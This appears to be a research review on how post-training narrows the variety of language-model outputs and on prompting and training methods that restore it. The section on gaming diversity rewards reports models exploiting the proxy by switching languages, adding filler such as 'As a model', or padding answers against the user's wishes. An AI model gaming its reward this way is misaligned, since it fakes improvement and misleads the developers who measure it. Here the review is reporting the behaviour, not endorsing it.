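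2. The model writes all five in one reply, so the earlier answers are in its input when it writes the later ones.
3. The user reads the whole list, or a program draws one answer in proportion to the stated probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

For the lighthouse story, a model might offer the ferry with a probability of 0.35, the grandmother with 0.25, the bank manager with 0.20, the job advertisement with 0.12 and a fifth opening with 0.08. The program would then pick the bank manager one time in five.

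The method works because changing the request changes the most likely reply. A model that always gives its most likely reply will write the most typical opening when asked for one, but five different openings when asked for five, because a list that repeats the same sentence five times is very unlikely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities goes further than asking for a list, because the most likely reply then approximates the spread of answers the model learned in pretraining. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12), whereas direct requests kept producing states such as California and Texas.

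On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic diversity as asking for one answer at a time. It improved human evaluation scores by 25.7% and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited more than their smaller versions, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On poems, two variants of the method came close to the best combination of diversity and quality among the prompts tested. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but quality fell when they asked for too many answers in one reply.

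Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested similar prompts with and without the request for probabilities, on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, adding probabilities to a plain request for all the answers lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 92.4% to 93.8%. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered less than the plain request, at 77.6% for GPT-4o and 89.3% for Llama. These questions suit a list, so results might differ for stories. The probabilities that models state may also be unreliable, since *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites earlier work that found language models poorly calibrated when they give numbers.

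Another approach is to divide the possible answers into groups and sample from each. *SimpleStrat* does this and reports up to five times the coverage on questions with several answers. It gives the example of a model that chose rock in 99 of 100 games of rock-paper-scissors.

### What a model can still describe

Jang and colleagues also tested whether a model can describe a range of answers that it does not produce when asked for one answer at a time. They tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for single answers, including naming its bias and having it reason step by step. The average distance between its answers and the target distribution was between 0.43 and 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. When they asked for a list of examples or a set of probabilities, the distance was 0.03. However, the prompt stated the target and the model could copy it, so this comparison makes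 describing a range look easier than it usually is.

Their second test avoids that problem. They took 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people. The distance between its answers and the real public's was 0.46. For 57% of the pairs of person and question they checked, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. When they instead asked it what share of the public would choose each option, the distance fell to 0.22. The tuned model therefore retained information about how people disagree that did not appear in its individual answers.

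The same failure became worse at each stage of post-training. An Olmo 2 model's average distance from a set of artificial targets was 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. The base model was already an imperfect sampler, and RLVR added less error than SFT or DPO did.

Giving a model a persona doesn't reliably make its answers vary more. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) counted the survey questions on which a model gave the same response every time. There were 10 when the prompt gave no persona and between 6 and 17 when it did, depending on the group the persona represented. Models fine-tuned to represent the same groups had between 0 and 7.

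Changing the wording helped more. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona, the distance from the Pew results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. In a smaller test, changes to spacing and punctuation had no such effect. Paraphrasing the request also made four open models' answers to open-ended survey questions more varied. Real users word the same request in different ways, so an experiment that repeats one exact prompt may overstate how much the answers they receive overlap. But many of the stories in Hamilton and Mimno's study featured lighthouses even though the researchers used five different requests, and Jang and colleagues note that their method cannot add options that the model's distribution excludes.

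### The chat format

Variety can also depend on the chat template, the hidden turn markers that assistant models learn in post-training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with and without the template. Diversity was higher without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B completed short everyday stories, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between completions from 0.19 to 0.38. They also requested a random news item 1,024 times. The results were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also included sports, health and politics without it.

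Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only some of the variety. Raising the temperature also had less effect with the template than without it. Asking for creativity inside the template had mixed results, as these figures for a small Llama model show. The first two rows give embedding distance and the last two give entropy, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

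| Task | Template | Template, asked to be creative | Bare request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Explanations | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Travel recommendations | 2.10 | 3.51 | 3.13 |
| Book recommendations | 2.15 | 0.95 | 3.23 |

The request for creativity helped a great deal with travel but barely changed the stories, and the book recommendations became much more repetitive.

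Removing the template can worsen performance on some tasks. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on examples in the chat format. When they then left out the template, the model's score on school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%. Answers to general questions also had a lower win rate without the template, as scored by a reward model. However, the model's score on short programming problems rose from 16% to 30%.

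Some of the added variety may come from using a format that the tuned model has not learned. Yun and colleagues trained another version on bare requests from the start, which helps separate this from the effect of the markers. On short stories, the chat-trained model's embedding distance was 0.36 with its template and 0.47 without it. The version trained on bare requests scored 0.40, so less than a third of the gain remained once the bare format was familiar. On a set of more imaginative story prompts, about four-fifths of the gain remained. The markers do seem to limit variety, but how much depends heavily on the task.

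### A narrow default or a lost ability?

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which training can narrow a model. In default collapse, the model keeps expressing one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. In a loss of in-context steerability, the model becomes worse at adopting another perspective that the prompt describes and tells it to follow. Freeburg's experiment with em dashes illustrates the difference. When told not to use them, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped, but GPT-4.1 still used some.

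Dierking and colleagues used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. For each of six values, they trained two copies of a model to favour opposite sides, then tested both on new questions. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed instructions in both directions. To test whether a model that failed to follow an instruction could still recognise the right answer, they also described a perspective and asked the model which answer matched it.

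GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 all became less steerable after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives average results for Llama. The last column shows how the narrowed copies did after further training on only the recognition questions.

| | Before training | After SFT on one side | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions towards either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
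| Recognises the matching answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

SFT did more than set a default answer, because the copies almost never chose the other answer when told to. On most of these questions, they also failed to recognise which answer the instruction called for. Both abilities returned after a small amount of recognition training, while the default mostly stayed in place. This suggests that SFT had not erased what the model needed to represent the other side, although prompts could no longer bring it out. However, the recognition questions resembled the steering instructions, so the training may also have taught the model how to do the test.

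The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. An AI judge rated how well the answers followed an instruction to take the untrained side, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral, and the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. So some copies that never chose the untrained side in multiple-choice questions could still argue for it.

Preference training had similar effects. After DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default was almost completely one-sided at every strength of the KL penalty. But steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest, so we can't infer from a narrow default how well a model will respond to instructions. With RLHF on Llama, the trained side's share of default answers was 52% under the strongest penalty and 92% under the weakest. Even when only 55% of the preference labels favoured that side, its share reached 70% under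 the weakest penalty. The RLHF results are less certain, because many of these models gave little probability to either of the answer letters used in the test.

Dierking and colleagues trained each copy of the model on one side of one value, which is much more one-sided than a commercial developer's training. They also studied values, not prose style. Their experiment shows that training can weaken a model's response to instructions, but not how often released assistants become less responsive to instructions about style.

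### Variety that users have to ask for

Some prompts recover variety, which shows that post-training leaves some of it in the model, but the recovered variety may be shallow. Suppose the model gives everyone the same five lighthouse openings with the probabilities listed earlier. Two users who each draw one will get the same opening about 25% of the time. That is far better than 100%, but a thousand users would still share five openings. Lists can also repeat from one request to the next. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated "quasar" across its lists of unrelated nouns. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* similarly criticizes methods that diversify a small set of answers, because they start to repeat long before a user with a long search has seen enough.

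Verbalized sampling increased semantic diversity in creative writing, but that doesn't show whether the texts had fewer stock phrases or more varied sentences, since five openings with different plots can share a style. Simple changes don't always make the content more varied either. Wu and colleagues found that changing sampling settings and prompts was not enough to undo the narrowing in book reviews and code, and skipping Olmo 3's reasoning recovered little of its lost variety in stories.

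Most people ask for one story and get the default. They may not know that asking for five would get them something different, and they can't remove the template from an ordinary chat product. A developer could have the product request five answers and show the user only one. That would give more variety to people who never learn special prompts, but the model would have to write about five times as much text for each answer a user reads.

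## Can training be changed to keep variety and quality?

Special prompts help only the people who use them. Several research groups have instead tried to make a model's answers more varied by changing the examples, reward, objective or instructions used in post-training. Most report much higher diversity scores with little or no loss of quality. But they often test diversity with a score similar to the one they trained on, and most of the quality ratings come from language models.

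### Different training examples

Preference training usually contrasts an answer that scored well with one that scored badly. The method in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, called DivPO, also considers how unusual each answer is:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores go into a good group, and answers near the bottom into a poor group. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 25%, the good group starts at 0.75 and the poor group ends at 0.25.
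3. The method takes the most unusual answer from the good group and the most common one from the poor group.
4. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on this pair.

An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool, or if another language model picks it out. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. DivPO produced up to 30% more variety than the starting model and up to 45.6% more than the equivalent DPO training. For stories, the paper reports a 74.6% increase. One of the story tests asked only for five keywords to fit a title, so variety was easy to count, but the test didn't cover plot or style.

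DivPO can choose only among answers that the model already gives. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) therefore adds answers from the base model. The tuned model rewrites these, a filter removes unsafe or unhelpful ones, and the preference pairs favour answers that add variety. This should bring in new ideas, but if one model rewrites all the answers, they could still share its style.

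Neither method prevents losses during SFT, the stage that removed the most variety from Olmo's stories. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tries to reduce those losses by adding annotations to the training data to anchor the content of the model's writing. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained this way avoided about 85% of the loss in semantic diversity that standard SFT caused, and it did as well as the standard version on knowledge and reasoning tests. The model is small by current standards, but standard SFT reduced diversity more in larger models, so the method may matter more for them.

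### Rewarding distinct answers

The standard reward ignores how often a model gives the same answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed that with a method called DARLING. For each prompt, the model writes a group of *n* answers, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. The reward for an answer is then

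$$r_{\text{new}}(y_i)=r(y_i)\times\frac{\text{other answers with a different meaning}}{n-1}$$

Suppose the model writes four openings for the lighthouse story, and two of them are versions of the ferry opening. As in ordinary GRPO, training reinforces the openings that have a positive advantage, meaning their reward is above the group's average.

| Opening | Quality | Advantage on quality alone | Distinctness | New reward | New advantage |
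|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 0.90 | +0.10 | 2/3 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Ferry, reworded | 0.86 | +0.06 | 2/3 | 0.57 | −0.08 |
| Grandmother | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Job advertisement | 0.64 | −0.16 | 1 | 0.64 | −0.01 |

Training on quality alone reinforces both ferry openings, while adding the distinctness weight reinforces only the grandmother opening. If a later group contains two grandmother openings and one ferry opening, the ferry opening gets the advantage, so the reward keeps discouraging whichever opening has become common. Multiplying quality by the weight also limits the reward for nonsense, since an opening with a quality of 0.1 can't receive more than 0.1. But the weight is strong enough that the advertisement, the weakest of the four openings, receives a higher reward than the best ferry opening.

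Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts, using eight answers per prompt and a reward model to score quality. They compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO, DivPO, and a version of GRPO that gives unlikely answers a higher reward. GPT-4o judged the general answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing. The Elo column shows ratings computed from comparisons between models, and the last column comes from NoveltyBench.

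| Version | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing (Elo) | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO favouring unlikely answers | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| GRPO favouring unlikely answers | 69.5% | 1,346 | 3.15 |
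| DARLING | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

With GRPO, the smaller model lost more than half of its distinct answers, which is further evidence that RL against a reward model can reduce variety. DARLING avoided this loss and gained the most on both quality tests. However, Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the last column measures almost exactly what DARLING was rewarded for.

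Much of DARLING's improvement in quality comes from leaving out a step in GRPO, though Li and colleagues credit the diversity reward. GRPO normally divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which turns tiny, noisy differences between answers into large updates. When Li and colleagues removed this division from ordinary GRPO too, the smaller model's AlpacaEval win rate rose to 52.6%, and its win rate on another set of creative prompts rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, compared with 68.8% for DARLING. The gain in variety does depend on the diversity reward, because GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers.

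DARLING also beat GRPO on competition mathematics, where correct solutions earn a reward of 1. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING averaged 26.9% accuracy on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% with GRPO, and had a 61.0% chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts, compared with 53.4%.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards novelty token by token. A small network predicts how the language model's internal state will change after each token. When the language model picks something other than its most likely token, it receives a bonus equal to the network's prediction error, which shrinks as a choice becomes familiar. On summaries of Reddit posts by Gemma 2B, RLHF cut the distinct n-gram score from 0.404 after SFT to 0.213, and the bonus raised it to 0.284. Average similarity in meaning rose from 0.538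 to 0.702 with RLHF and fell only to 0.672 with the bonus. The method therefore recovered over a third of the lost variety in wording but less than a fifth of the lost variety in meaning. Quality held up, as measured by the reward model used in training.

### A different objective

Another group of remedies changes the distribution that training aims for. With equal rewards, the standard objective preserves whatever preferences the reference model had. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which picks a familiar good answer *z* as an anchor and raises the reward of less familiar good answers. To make a good answer *y* as likely as *z* at the optimum, its reward has to be

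$$\tilde r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose three good styles have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. Raising the second style's reward to 1.05 and the third's to 1.09 gives each style a probability of one third. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this method improves diversity without reducing quality on language and chemistry tasks. The method depends on the threshold for a good answer, because an answer just above it becomes as likely as the best one.

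Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, start from a different question. They ask which distribution has the most entropy, meaning the widest spread, among all those that earn at least the average reward of the RLHF optimum. If the model must also stay as close to the reference as the RLHF optimum does, the answer is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\lambda_2}{1+\lambda_2}}\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_1\,r(y)}{1+\lambda_2}\right)$$

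where λ₁ and λ₂ are set by the quality and closeness limits. The exponent on the reference model is below 1, whereas typicality bias pushes it above 1. If λ₂ is 1, the exponent is ½, and three equally good styles move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The effective number of styles rises from 2.80 to 2.95. A second version drops the reference model altogether, which saves memory but leaves the reward alone to keep the text sensible.

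On four small Qwen and Llama models trained on preference pairs, both versions of the method that separates entropy from the KL penalty gave more varied answers than standard preference training. An earlier method that also separates the two was less reliable. On Llama 3.1 8B, it produced the least variety of all the methods compared, and answer quality fell below the starting model's.

However, high entropy over texts does not guarantee the variety of ideas that users care about. If a model can produce ten good wordings of the ferry opening and one of the grandmother opening, spreading probability evenly over the eleven texts gives the ferry opening a 91% chance. MARA has the same problem when it makes individual texts equally likely.

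Sinha and colleagues use a method called inverse probability scaling, which balances outcomes instead of texts. The model writes a group of answers, and the program divides each answer's reward by the share of the group with the same outcome. In the lighthouse group, the two ferry openings make up half of the answers, so their rewards double to 1.80 and 1.72. The other two openings each make up a quarter, so the reward rises to 3.20 for the grandmother opening and 2.56 for the advertisement. Both are above the group average of 2.32, so training would reinforce the advertisement too, although it scored lowest on quality.

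At the end of this process, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO found only one, while the scaled version found all four. The method suits tasks with a clear list of outcomes and a reward near zero for wrong ones. In writing, it could produce a lot of poor text. If one good story earns a reward of 1 and a hundred bad ones earn 0.01 each, half of what the model writes will be bad.

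Replacing the usual KL penalty with another divergence has had mixed results. *The Choice of Divergence* reported gains in both accuracy and coverage, but Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which forward KL increased diversity but reduced quality. *SAGE* (2026) surveys attempts to weaken or replace the penalty in RLVR and concludes that they often make training unstable, with models losing accuracy on single attempts or exploiting the reward. A true forward KL towards the ideal distribution is also hard to minimise because, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out, this would require samples from that distribution.

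### One model, several roles

All these methods make a model's answers more varied for every prompt, including prompts with one right answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), from the University of Washington, makes variety optional. Its method, MoDA, adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the system prompt and trains one model to answer differently in each role. Training works as follows:

1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times, and a reward model scores the answers. These scores set a quality threshold for the prompt.
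2. During training, the model answers the prompt once in each of six roles.
3. Every answer earns a quality reward that levels off above the threshold. An answer that reaches the threshold also earns a diversity reward equal to half its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five.
4. The program subtracts penalties for excessive length, for switching language and for mentioning the role, then applies a GRPO update.

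The threshold is the lowest of the five scores plus a multiple of the difference between the highest score and the average. If the scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the multiple is 1, the threshold is 0.7. Under this rule, the advertisement in the lighthouse group would get no reward for being different. The two ferry openings would get almost none, because each has a near-duplicate.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts, a fifth of them open-ended. They also trained versions with DARLING and DivPO, and tested all the models with reasoning turned off. In table cells with two numbers, the first is the average embedding distance between answers and the second is their quality. The last column shows average accuracy on seven general tests.

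| Version | Open-ended requests | NoveltyBench | Scientific hypotheses | New paper ideas | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.224 / 4.58 | 0.144 / 4.03 | 0.155 / 4.25 | 62.9% |
| DARLING | 0.203 | 0.281 / 5.24 | 0.222 / 3.44 | 0.541 / 2.33 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.380 / 4.87 | 0.198 / 3.89 | 0.233 / 3.96 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.470 / 5.47 | 0.547 / 3.80 | 0.176 / 3.96 | 73.2% |

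MoDA raised both variety and quality on NoveltyBench. It made hypotheses much more varied with a small loss of quality, while paper ideas lost some quality and hardly changed in variety. The paper's headline figure of 265% more diversity comes from the open-ended requests, and the quality figure paired with it is the general accuracy in the last column. The model was tested for accuracy without a role, so those tests don't measure the quality of its varied answers. Two multiple-choice tests account for more than four-fifths of the rise in accuracy.

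Some of the variety comes from the role prompts. MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than the original model's when both used the same prompts, a much smaller gap than 265%. Training with only the diversity reward produced the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles.

Without a role, the model goes back to its standard behaviour. That is useful for a factual question, but someone who asks for one story still gets the default unless the product assigns a role. A company could assign a role at random to each creative request, and two users would then get the same one in a sixth of cases.

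### Can a model game a diversity reward?

A diversity score is a proxy like any other reward, and models exploit it. Li and colleagues tried replacing DARLING's classifier with a score that measured the share of an answer's four-word sequences found in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model learned to write in other languages or comment on how hard the problem was, which produced new word sequences without helping to solve the problem. Single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO with no diversity reward.

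Models can exploit embedding distances in similar ways. MoDA includes its language penalty because, without it, the model sometimes mixed languages and quality dropped. The other safeguards did not stop one version, based on GLM-4-9B, from learning to begin its answers with pointless phrases such as "As a model", because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. Its quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70, and deleting the phrases recovered some of the loss.

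When the researchers trained Qwen with reasoning turned on, the average distance between answers to the same open-ended request rose from 0.136 to 0.909. That is a cosine similarity of about 0.09, close to that of unrelated texts, although answers to the same request should have something in common. On NoveltyBench, distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800, and quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

Rewarding a diversity score does not guarantee that the score improves. Sun and colleagues tested an older method that adds two diversity scores, one for wording and one for meaning, to the RLHF reward. In three of four models, this method produced Reddit summaries that were more similar in meaning than those produced by ordinary RLHF.

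A classifier trained on human labels is harder to fool, but it can still reward differences that users don't want. In an example from the DARLING paper, a user asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet and said no explanation was necessary. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with several lines of reasons. The paper presents the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their reasons differ, even though the user had said reasons were unnecessary.

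*Forty Shades of Blue* also measured diversity with a classifier that was not used in training. On the open-ended requests, MoDA raised that classifier's score from 0.400 to 0.472, more than DARLING or DivPO did. The improvement therefore extends beyond the trained score, although the 18% gain is much smaller than the 265% gain on the trained score, and the two scales are not directly comparable.

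### Patterns the scores miss

A real improvement in a diversity score can leave other kinds of sameness untouched. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, examined emotional arcs (such as a fall into grief followed by recovery) and types of opening (such as a line of dialogue or a description of the weather) in creative writing. Both became less varied even when the researchers used training methods designed to preserve diversity. A preliminary explanation is that the reward contains implicit preferences, which training exploits and so amplifies.

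DARLING's arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose four stories take place in a lighthouse, a bank, a school and a desert, and the classifier treats all four as different. Each has a distinctness of 1, so the new reward equals the old one. If three stories end hopefully and score 0.80 while the fourth ends bleakly and scores 0.75, the bleak story has an advantage of −0.04 and the others +0.01. Further training then makes bleak endings rarer, despite the diversity reward.

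MoDA's answers contain a small example of the same kind. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on best-book lists, the original Qwen model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named a different book in each of its six roles, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Counting distinct titles would give these answers the maximum score, but a reader would notice that "night" keeps recurring.

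Using more scores narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In the Olmo experiment, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that the final models' stories still counted as logically independent, with NLI scores above 1, although their embedding distance had fallen by more than 60%. A developer who tracked only the NLI score would have seen little wrong. Developers could add emotional arcs and openings to the diversity reward, but someone has to think of each pattern first, and the reward may then favour another unmeasured pattern. The workshop paper's abstract gives no figures for the size of the loss, so it is a warning about what the other methods leave out, not evidence that their gains are false.

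### Rewards for good prose

Variety is of little use if the prose is poor, and the remedies above rely on general reward models for quality. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built reward models specifically for writing. They used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and edited by professional writers, with quality scores from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The reward models were trained to score each edited version above the original. The two versions share a subject and most of their content, so comparing them isolates the quality of the writing better than comparing two separate answers does.

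To test the reward models, they collected 4,729 judgements of writing quality, more than half of them by experts. The best reward model agreed with 74% of the judgements. General language models such as GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 did little better than guessing, and especially badly when a human had written one of the texts. In one example, a model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature. GPT-4o's poor performance also weakens the quality results for DARLING, because GPT-4o was the judge in several of DARLING's tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the DARLING model highest on originality and avoiding clichés, but nobody checked those ratings with expert readers.

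Chakrabarty and colleagues had a language model find weak passages in a draft and rewrite them in several ways, then used a reward model to choose the best version. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than a point. This agreement is well above chance, though the writers were judging quality and did not have to use the text for anything.

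This experiment used the reward model only to choose among finished revisions, and RL would put far more optimisation pressure on it. Many of the training pairs contrast machine text with human-edited text, so the reward model may partly have learned to recognise signs of human editing. A model trained against it could then learn to imitate those signs without writing better. The test set also included pairs written entirely by people or entirely by models, so the reward model probably learned something else too. But a single score for good prose could create a new house style, since it would reward the same editors' taste in every answer.

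Written rubrics could divide that score into separate requirements, such as defining each new term or putting the main point first. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) argues for this approach in image generation, where a judge applies explicit criteria and gives a pass or a fail. The rewards fluctuated much less during training than those from ordinary reward models, which reduce many qualities to one number. The method still needed a KL penalty to limit the loss of variety, so a rubric alone may not preserve variety. No published study seems to have trained a model on a rubric for clear prose and then tested whether readers understood the result better. The closest work is the verifier that kept mathematical solutions checkable, but it needs problems with known answers.
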